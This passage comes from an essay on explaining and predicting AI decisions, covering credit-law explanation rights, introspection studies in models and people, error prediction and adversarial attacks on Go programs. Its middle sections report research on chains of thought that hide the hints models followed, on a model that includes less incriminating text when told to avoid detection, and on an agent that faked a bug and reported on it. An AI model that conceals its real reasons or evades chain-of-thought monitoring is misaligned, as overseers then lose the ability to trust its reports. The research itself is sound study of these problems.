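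No available method can meet the stricter requirement for a large network. The procedure actually applied is the long calculation itself, and the court has ruled out handing that over. A counterfactual is true of the model, but it describes one crossing of the decision boundary, not the principles that determine where the boundary lies. If the model is a weighted sum of a few inputs, a company can satisfy both parts of the judgment in a paragraph. The ruling therefore gives lenders some reason to prefer readable models, though it doesn't require them.

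### The EU AI Act: a right with nothing yet to apply to

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, as when a loan officer refuses an applicant because of a score. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the affected person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

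Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, however, the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 can be in force without having any practical effect. European Commission slides circulated in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) had explained this when the delay was still a proposal. Credit assessment is among the delayed uses, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so a refused borrower can expect to rely on Article 86 from December 2027.

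A lender can describe the system's role without any explanation method. It has to say, for instance, that an officer sees the score and refuses nearly everyone below zero. The phrase "main elements of the decision" is vaguer, and the article doesn't define it. If it means the variables that counted most, lenders will probably use attributions, and it's uncertain what those leave out. If it means the officer's own reasons, the explanation depends on how well people can report their criteria.

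### United States: the principal reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The rule's official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

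The commentary also describes a form of attribution that a lender with a scoring system may use to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. In the earlier example of the applicant with one late payment, suppose that people who narrowly pass earn €50,000, owe 35% and have no late payments.

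| Compared with | Income | Debt | Late payments | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Applicants who only just passed | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Her late payment is the only reason under the first comparison, but her income is also a reason under the second. Both comparisons are correct and the commentary allows either, so two lenders with the same formula could lawfully give her different reasons.

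The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn its main guidance on how these duties apply to complex models. Its Circular 2022-03 said that lenders may not use algorithms so complex that the lenders can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that those who rely on after-the-fact explanations must be able to check them. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists this circular among the documents withdrawn in May 2025. The law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* mentions multiple withdrawn items on refusals by AI or complex credit models. These probably include a 2023 circular that warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when it wasn't the real one.

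The withdrawal changes less than it might seem to. The NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the notice doesn't dispute the content of any of the documents. According to the Maine Credit Union League's *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the notice states that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" and that the bureau won't enforce or rely on the guidance during its review. In *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis counted at least 33 guidance documents still in effect. More importantly, the Act and Regulation B still bind lenders, with no exemption for neural networks, and the commentary is still the official reading of the rule.

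Current methods can produce the required list for any model. For a weighted sum, the list is exact once the lender has chosen a baseline. For a network, the list can be correct as a comparison with the baseline and still mislead an applicant who treats it as advice. Suppose she has neither a steady job nor a guarantor, and the lender compares her with someone who has both. The lists for models A and B would contain the same two reasons, with equal weight. If she then found a job and applied again, the lender would approve her using B but refuse her again using A.

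## Can a model, or a human expert, report its own criteria?

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got 95. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced that calculation and found the two paths described earlier, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, with no carrying.

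Haiku's reply describes a correct way to add, but not the way Haiku did it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model may have learned to do sums and to explain them separately. It would have learned to explain them by imitating explanations written by people, who carried the 1. It would have learned to add by getting the numbers right, with no explanation to copy, so it could arrive at a different method.

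Ordinary training on text never compares how a model adds with how it explains addition. On a school textbook, a model that accurately described its own two paths would get a higher loss than one that described carrying. Haiku's attention heads can still copy from the tokens where it did the addition, so a lost record doesn't explain the problem either.

One exchange about one sum is weak evidence about self-reports in general. To test self-reports, researchers need independent evidence of what produced an answer to compare with the model's account. Tracing can provide this evidence, but in 2025 it took Anthropic a few hours of work even for prompts of a few dozen words. Most researchers therefore introduce a cause of the answer themselves and check whether the model mentions it.

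### What a chain of thought leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it matches what produced the answer. It is more likely to be faithful than Haiku's account of its sum, because the model reads the text back as it continues, so the text can be part of the calculation, though it need not be. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. But the researchers found no sign of any calculation when Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that led to that answer.

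In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test with planted causes, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the prompt included worked examples whose right answer was always option (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that matched a cue, and only one mentioned the cue. One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without a cue, the model's explanation was that such shots are part of soccer. When the cue favoured "implausible", its explanation was that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf.

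Those models are long out of date, and their developers hadn't trained them to reason at length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that were trained to do so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, then looked at cases where the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and an answer key obtained without permission. In those cases, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space didn't cause the omissions.

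*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights, using the same six kinds of hint. Across 498 questions, the rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge following an earlier answer of their own, doing so 35.5% of the time.

I don't read these higher numbers as progress since 2025, because the rate also depends on how the cases are scored. Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates between 69.7% and 82.6%. For hints from a professor, the methods sometimes agreed barely more than they would by chance (kappa 0.06). The differences between models are much larger than those between scoring methods, so some models probably are more open than others, but rates from different studies can't be compared directly.

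Which text we look at also matters, because a reasoning model produces a chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where the model had given the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Hint words in the chain of thought | Hint words in the answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
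| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

Someone who sees only the answer would miss most mentions of the hint. In the extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, none of the 819 answers contained a hint word, although 93% of the chains of thought did.

The 11.8% could be too high or too low because it comes from a word search. The search misses a chain that describes the professor as "someone who seems to know the subject". It also counts a chain as an acknowledgement if the chain uses "source" or "pattern" in an ordinary sense, or mentions the professor's opinion only to dismiss it.

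Even a model that acknowledged every hint would leave most of its criterion unstated. The hint explains why the model switched from answer C to answer A, but not how the model first chose C.

AI companies also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. A chain is called monitorable if it reveals misbehaviour, even if it leaves out much else. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial".

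OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. This finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection, and in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. Still, the more control a model has over its chain of thought, the less we can learn from that text about what produced the answer. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

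### Weights that a model could report

Hints test whether a model reports an influence it arguably shouldn't have had. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) asked about a legitimate influence and got better results. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as two flats, using randomly drawn weights for attributes like natural light and quiet surroundings. The training examples contained only choices and never stated the weights. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

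The weights the models reported had a correlation of roughly 0.5 with the ones they had learned. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't have got this result by repeating what people usually want from a flat, whereas Haiku's account of carrying the 1 could have come from any textbook. When the researchers trained the models to report some of their weights correctly, the correlation for other choices rose to about 0.75. The models also got better at describing preferences that the researchers hadn't given them.

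So applying a criterion and describing it don't have to be separate skills, and the gap between them partly reflects what developers have trained for. But a correlation of 0.5 means that the reports account for only a quarter of the variation in the weights. The criterion in this task could also be put into words, because it was a short weighted sum of attributes with everyday names. Training a model to report its criteria correctly requires knowing what they are, and nobody knows the criteria behind most of what a large model does.

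It's also unclear how the models produced their reports. They may have had some access to the weights, or they may have predicted which flats they would choose and inferred the weights from that, much as an outside observer could. The difference doesn't matter to a user who only wants an accurate report.

### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's models for the representations that self-reports draw on. For each token in the vocabulary, which for simplicity we can think of as a word, they looked for a direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, either now or later in the text. They calculated how a small change to a layer's representation h changes the last layer's representation, then averaged this over many positions in a thousand texts:

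J = average of (change in last layer's representation / change in h)

word scores = W × J × h

Here J is a table of numbers and W holds the weights of the model's final step. (A rescaling step between J and W is left out.) The averaging is meant to pick out what the model is generally disposed to output, rather than what it happens to output in one text.

The researchers could use these directions to edit a report as well as read it. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "soccer", but after they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby". They then split the full representation of a concept into a part made of 16 word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping in another concept's word part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared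 with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. Most of what the model represents about a concept is apparently in a form that it can't report from directly.

In one experiment on line breaks, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of limited width and three different tasks. In each task, they replaced any reportable count in the forties with one in the sixties.

| Task | Reportable count present? | Normal response | Response after the swap |
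|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | No | Breaks the line in about the right place | Unchanged |
| Say how many characters the line has | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F | S |

Across 11 passages, Sonnet did all three tasks well. It used the line's length each time, but put the length into reportable form only when the question required it. Sonnet can therefore correctly say that a line has 46 characters, even though the reportable form of that number does not affect where it breaks the line. A test that only compared its answer with the true length would not reveal this.

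Other steps are both used and reportable. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6, and similar swaps worked in 70% of such questions. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21 and 42 appeared in reportable form before the answer, 49. Opus could therefore, in principle, truthfully report those intermediate results. But it may not be able to report how it added 4 and 17 to get 21, if its method resembles Haiku's.

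The method has gaps that could make the reportable part look smaller than it is. It finds only concepts named by a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two unrelated words. Some of the words it returns made no sense to the researchers. They also have no rule for predicting which tasks will use the reportable form, so a user who asks a model for its reasons can't tell in advance whether the answer will concern the representation that mattered.

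### Stockings, faces and bicycles

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division with one in the human brain, where circuits adjust a reader's posture without the reader noticing. Psychologists have found that people are also often wrong about why they made a choice, even when they think they had a reason.

Nisbett and Wilson collected the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly all of them said it had not.

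Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who give such reasons are applying common beliefs about what usually causes such a choice, not observing their own thinking. In another study, participants read a job applicant's file that varied in details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview, then said how each detail had affected their judgements of her. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone, and their guesses closely matched the participants' reports. Except for judgements of her intelligence, neither the guesses nor the reports matched the details' actual effects. Anthropic explains Haiku's mistake in a very similar way, with the training text taking the place of the common beliefs.

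Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to explain choices they hadn't made. An experimenter showed participants photographs of two women, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they readily explained the choice, sometimes citing a detail found only in the photograph they were holding, such as earrings. These explanations were much like those for real choices on measures such as detail and certainty. The researchers called this choice blindness.

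Such experiments use minor choices between nearly identical options, so they may exaggerate how bad people are at this. Ericsson and Simon objected in 1980 that the results depend on when people report and what they report on. They argued that someone who thinks aloud while working on a problem can accurately report the steps that pass through her attention, even if she can't later explain what caused them. Something similar may be true of models, whose intermediate results, like 21 and 42, seem easier to report than the processes that produced them.

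The philosopher Michael Polanyi claimed more generally in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a familiar face among a million others but can't say how. A witness can still give the police a good likeness by choosing among pictures of noses, eyes and mouths, so some of this knowledge can be passed on without a description.

Another of his examples was cycling, which he had discussed in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, and for a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't help anyone ride. So a criterion can have a short statement that a person with the skill could neither produce nor use.

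### What experts say they weigh

Experts might report their criteria more accurately than shoppers, since they make similar decisions many times and often have to justify them. Psychologists test this by giving an expert many cases described by the same few variables, fitting a weighted sum to her decisions, and comparing the fitted weights with the ones she states. In an invented example, a loan officer asked to divide 100 points by importance might give 40 to income, 30 to debt and 30 to late payments, while the sum that best reproduces her decisions has weights of 15, 15 and 70.

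Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971 and found that people typically overstated how much they used minor variables and understated how much they relied on a few major ones. In a 1972 study by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, stockbrokers with more years in the job tended to describe their own weights less accurately. Evans and colleagues (1995) found that British general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs generally used fewer variables than they said they did. If the EU AI Act comes to require a loan officer's own reasons, his account may well have the same faults.

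Some of the mismatch comes from the fitted weights, which are also an imperfect description of an expert's criteria. If applicants with low incomes also tend to have high debts, quite different weights can reproduce the officer's decisions about equally well. This is the Rashomon effect again, applied to a person. Around 1990, Reilly and Doherty showed students several sets of fitted weights and asked which was their own, and many could pick it out. People may therefore know more about their criteria than they can express as points out of 100.

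People's reports also look more accurate in more recent work. Morris and colleagues (2025) had participants choose between options with several listed attributes, much as Plunkett and colleagues did with models, and found that participants' reports of how they had chosen were fairly accurate. Both people and models seem to report their criteria best when they are weighing a few named, visible attributes. A radiologist's sense that a shadow looks wrong is closer to Polanyi's example of recognizing faces, and a list of weights may have little to do with how she decides.

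### Is it a double standard?

If people are this unreliable about their own criteria, it may seem unfair to demand more of models. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in 2019 that much of the demand for transparent algorithms is a double standard. We don't ask a judge to explain a ruling by describing her neurons. We accept reasons in terms of what she believed and was trying to achieve, although the actual causes may include prejudices and moods she doesn't know about. They concluded that algorithms should generally be explained at the same level, and that requiring an account of their internal workings asks too much.

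The argument refutes the common view that a human decision is transparent because a human can explain it. The shoppers explained their choice of stockings, and their explanations were wrong. But it doesn't follow that a model's stated reasons are as useful as a person's. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a stricter standard for algorithms in some situations. Whether they are right depends partly on whether people's reasons have advantages that a model's reasons lack.

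Being able to question people is less of an advantage over models than it seems, since the shoppers, when asked directly about position, denied that it had affected their choices. Models are in some ways easier to question. A lender can run the same application through a model a thousand times, changing one detail each time. A loan officer would not put up with that, and would remember the earlier versions anyway. Researchers can also edit a model's representations to check its account, as they did with the spider.

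Questioning has another use, because the reasons people give can influence what they do next. In a 2014 paper, Johansson and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second round of choices, and participants tended to prefer the face they had been tricked into defending. A loan officer who tells one applicant that late payments were decisive may feel bound to treat the next one in the same way. An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so the reasons the model gives one applicant won't affect how it treats another unless someone carries them over.

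Training can create a similar link in models. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its conduct. They tested it without interruption, in situations where an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 meant admitting the fake and 1 meant presenting it as real. Suppressing the ethical concepts that the training had added raised it to 0.22. So a developer can change what a model does by training it on the reasons it would give, though one experiment with one model doesn't show how widely this works.

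People also share concepts. If an officer says that an applicant's income is "unstable", the applicant knows roughly which incomes he means, because both learned the word from similar cases. Models use the same words but may track different things, as with the "sentiment neuron" or Gemma's odd synonym "lack". The evidence from similarity judgements also supports this reply, though the difference is one of degree and training can reduce it. Shared concepts help a listener understand a report, but they don't make it true. In Nisbett and Wilson's study of the job applicant, shared beliefs made the wrong reports convincing.

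The best-supported reply is that people fail in familiar ways. People's mistakes on distorted photographs are more like other people's mistakes than like models'. A manager who gets an incomplete explanation from a loan officer can fill in much of what is missing because she knows that officers get tired, favour people like themselves and dislike admitting mistakes. She has no such experience with a network that identifies the hospital from an X-ray or miscounts the characters in a line because of a stray "@@".

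Even this advantage has limits. People were surprised that position affected which stockings they chose, and it took an experiment to find the effect. Some failures of models are also familiar. A model may adopt a professor's wrong answer and then argue for it, as teachers have seen students do, and a reader who suspects this can ask the question again without mentioning the professor. But when nobody has thought of the cue, neither the model's account nor the reader's experience of people gives any reason to repeat the question without it.

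## What can be predicted about a model whose criteria cannot be stated?

A hospital that can't find out what criteria its network uses may still want to know how often the network will be wrong, and about which patients. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes predictability from understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can follow the reasons for what it does. Neither property guarantees the other. A beginner who doesn't understand a good chess program's moves can still predict that it will beat her, and a physicist who understands how dice roll can't predict the next throw.

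Predicting which cases a network will get wrong is more useful than predicting how many. Suppose the network misreads 50 of 1,000 X-rays. Tests on past cases can reveal this 5% error rate in advance. If all 50 errors fall among 100 X-rays that staff can identify beforehand, such as those from one portable scanner, a radiologist can catch them by reviewing only those 100. If staff can't tell which X-rays are likely to be misread, she has to review all 1,000. Even if the network made only five such errors, she would still have to review all 1,000 unless the hospital was willing to accept those errors.

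Staff can use the scanner as a warning sign without knowing why it causes trouble, but they would need to know why to judge whether next year's scanner will cause the same trouble.

### Errors on questions that people find easy

The easiest way to pick out risky cases would be to ask people which ones look hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this works for language models. They gave 32 models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM) addition problems, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and practical tasks such as rewriting a schedule. They used 15 wordings for each kind of question.

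People estimated how likely an average person was to fail such questions, which gave each question a difficulty from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and naming the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto scored 92.

The models made more mistakes as difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty helps somewhat in predicting them. But the models made mistakes at almost every level, however easy. No LLaMA model got 60% of even the easiest questions right, after adjusting for guessing on the multiple-choice ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, although it was almost perfect on easy science questions. Zhou and colleagues describe how a user may see a model add 50-digit numbers, then fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

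The oldest models often produced nothing a user could mistake for an answer, which at least served as a warning. Models trained further on instructions and human feedback nearly always gave a plausible answer, and they rarely became more likely to decline as the questions got harder. They gave more right answers than the oldest models, but also more wrong ones. "Less reliable" in the title refers to the increase in wrong answers and the lack of a safe range, not to a fall in accuracy.

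In a second study, participants who judged whether the models' answers were correct often accepted wrong ones, even on questions that people recognise as hard. Errors that the models made and participants missed were acceptably rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check letter by letter. Most participants weren't experts, and experts might catch more errors in their own fields.

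### What one answer leads people to expect

People also judge a model by the answers they have already seen. If a new colleague solves a hard calculus problem, we assume she can do easier ones. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how this habit can lead people to get more wrong answers from a better model. In its example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus asks it only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If she asks the same number of questions in each, a third of the answers will be wrong.

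To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked participants how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them an answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Most random pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates, so the researchers favoured pairs that did.

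They then trained BERT, the older language model mentioned earlier, to predict people's estimates, and compared its predictions with the real answers of eight models. For each question, the score is

credit = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's estimate that it will, and α is the extra weight on the model's wrong answers. A person who relies on a model only when she is at least 99% sure corresponds to α = 99. The researchers scaled the averages so that 1 is perfect.

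| Certainty a person requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models in the 50% column and the worst in the 99% column. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The ranking in the 99% column is weak evidence for this, because only 0.013 separates first place from last and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The size of the scores is stronger evidence. With α = 99, almost all the weight is on questions that the model gets wrong, so a score of 0.38 means that people would have given it about a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This was true of all eight models, including the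 weakest.

Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated them systematically with models from 2025 or 2026. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in four models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the failures still occurred, but not how often. Newer models almost certainly make fewer mistakes on these questions, but that doesn't tell us whether people could guess which mistakes remain.

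### The Go program that lost to a weak strategy

A good record is even less informative when an opponent chooses the cases. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained another program purely to beat it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that this attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo.

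The attacker's strategy is otherwise poor, but it works because KataGo misjudges the danger to its own stones when they form a closed loop. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Even novices can easily learn to defend against it.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest, starting a small share of the training games from positions with such loops. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But the attacker won 92% of the time with a slight variation on its old strategy after it was trained further against the new program, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. The researchers also trained an attacker that won 91% of its games with a different strategy, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones. That attack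 worked less well when KataGo had more time to search for a move.

The second defence was to train KataGo against the latest attacker, then train the attacker against the improved KataGo, over nine rounds. With a little search, the final version beat nearly all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for that version, still beat it in 81% of games at a level of search where KataGo is superhuman. For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer and trained it to professional level, but it also lost to loops. The researchers suspect the cause is that these programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, which share the same blind spots.

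The flaw is easy to state, but the attempts to defend against it show that stating a flaw may do little to help fix it. To a person, the variants that beat the retrained programs look almost the same as the original attack, because they all involve a loop. KataGo learned to handle the loops in its training games without learning whatever they have in common with the others. A tester who replayed only the original attack would have seen it fail, even though the variants still worked.

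### Predicting failures from what a question demands

We can make better predictions if we measure several kinds of difficulty instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) describes 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each question on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A panel of five people scored a sample of the questions on the same scales and largely agreed with GPT-4o.

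The researchers tested 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. One version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities between 4 and 5 on the main reasoning scales. It got 90.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with typical demands of 2 or less on those scales, and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems with typical demands around 4 and sometimes 5. Averaging the two scores because both sets supposedly measure mathematical reasoning would have hidden this difference.

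To predict results on individual questions, they trained a random forest for each language model. The forest took the 18 demand scores and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimated the probability that the language model would be right. It used nothing from inside the language model. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the method ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

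| Basis of the prediction | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scores | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the question's text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Standard word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row is the usual test score, which is an average. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in the version published in *Nature* (2026) that an average gives every question the same chance of success, so it can't separate the likely failures from the rest. The demand scores also hold up best on entire benchmarks that the forest wasn't trained on.

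Suppose a predictor rated the risk of error for each of the radiologist's 1,000 X-rays, and the ratings for right and wrong readings followed two bell curves of equal width. To catch 45 of the 50 errors, she would have to review about 470 X-rays if the AUC was 0.84, 640 if it was 0.75 and 900 if it was 0.5. The convenient case where all the errors fall among 100 recognisable X-rays corresponds to an AUC of 0.97. So the method could save her a lot of work, but she would still be far from knowing which cases will fail.

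Some of the strongest models were also harder to predict on new benchmarks. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to show where the best models fail. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, claims accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be the AUC on familiar tasks, which isn't the share of predictions that were correct. The summary also says that GPT-5, released in 2025, improves on standard models but that performance falls as demands rise. It gives no figures for how well GPT-5's individual failures can be predicted.

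The scales may partly explain why people misjudge easy questions. When ten simple additions count as one question, each addition is easy, but each one adds to the chance of a slip. The scales can't replace a model's criterion, though, because they predict whether the model will probably be wrong, not what it will answer. They also need questions whose answers can be checked, and a lender deciding on a new applicant can't check the answer until years later.

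### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to send a case to a person if it is unlike those the model learned from. The model's own confidence is a poor guide to which cases these are. In the lender's three-variable formula, income is in thousands of euros. Suppose a clerk enters €40,000 as 40,000 instead of 40, for an applicant who owes 20% and has never paid late. The score is then 1,998.2 instead of 0.2, and the predicted probability of repayment is almost 100%. This prediction is more confident than the formula's prediction for any real applicant would be, even though nobody in the old records resembled this case.

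The lender would catch the mistake if it measured how far each new application is from the old ones and set aside any that is too far from even the closest. Someone has to set that limit. If 1% of ordinary applications exceed it, a lender that receives 100,000 a year will set aside 1,000 of them unnecessarily.

The distance between two photographs' raw pixel values depends heavily on things like brightness, so developers often compare representations from a late layer instead. But a representation keeps mainly the information that was useful in training. The hallway-light network, for example, maps the settings (1,0) and (0,1) to the same point, so no check on that point could tell them apart. Similarly, if a network discards whatever makes an input unusual, the input's representation will resemble those of ordinary inputs.

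Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would only partly predict errors. A network may correctly read an X-ray from a new scanner, yet miss an untreated collapsed lung in an ordinary-looking image if it learned to look for the chest tube used to treat the condition. An adversarial example can cause an error even though it barely differs from a normal photograph. The retrained versions of KataGo still lost to new loops, even though they had been trained on many loops and loops were no longer unfamiliar.

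### Weapons that pass their tests

These limits matter most in military use, where errors can kill and an enemy may try to cause them. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor or biased data may make military systems behave unpredictably and violate international law. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions.

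International law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and lawyers review new weapons for compliance. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, asks whether an AI system's good test results are enough if nobody knows how it turns its data into an output. The system may have produced the right answers by a faulty method, which could later produce a disastrous answer.

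He leaves the question open but expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. They might then set a minimum for each use, and require complete confidence for decisions such as whether to use nuclear weapons. He also doubts that a ban on unexplained systems would hold, since a state fighting for survival will want any weapon that gives it an advantage.

Medicine offers a precedent for relying on tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Trials had shown that these drugs worked and how often they did harm. On this view, a weapon or a diagnostic network that performs well in enough realistic tests needs no further explanation, and requiring an explanation could mean using a less accurate system.

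The argument holds for error rates if the tests resemble the use. Even then, many tests are needed. A system with an error rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 independent tests without a mistake, so a perfect result can't rule out that rate with more than 95% confidence. Tests that don't resemble the use can mislead. The pneumonia networks that scored best in tests at the training hospitals did worse elsewhere. Drug trials have the same problem when their patients differ from those who later take the drug. Weapons have a further problem that drugs don't, because an enemy has every reason to search for scenes that a weapon will misread. The attackers trained against KataGo searched in this way and found new weaknesses in programs that had passed the earlier tests.

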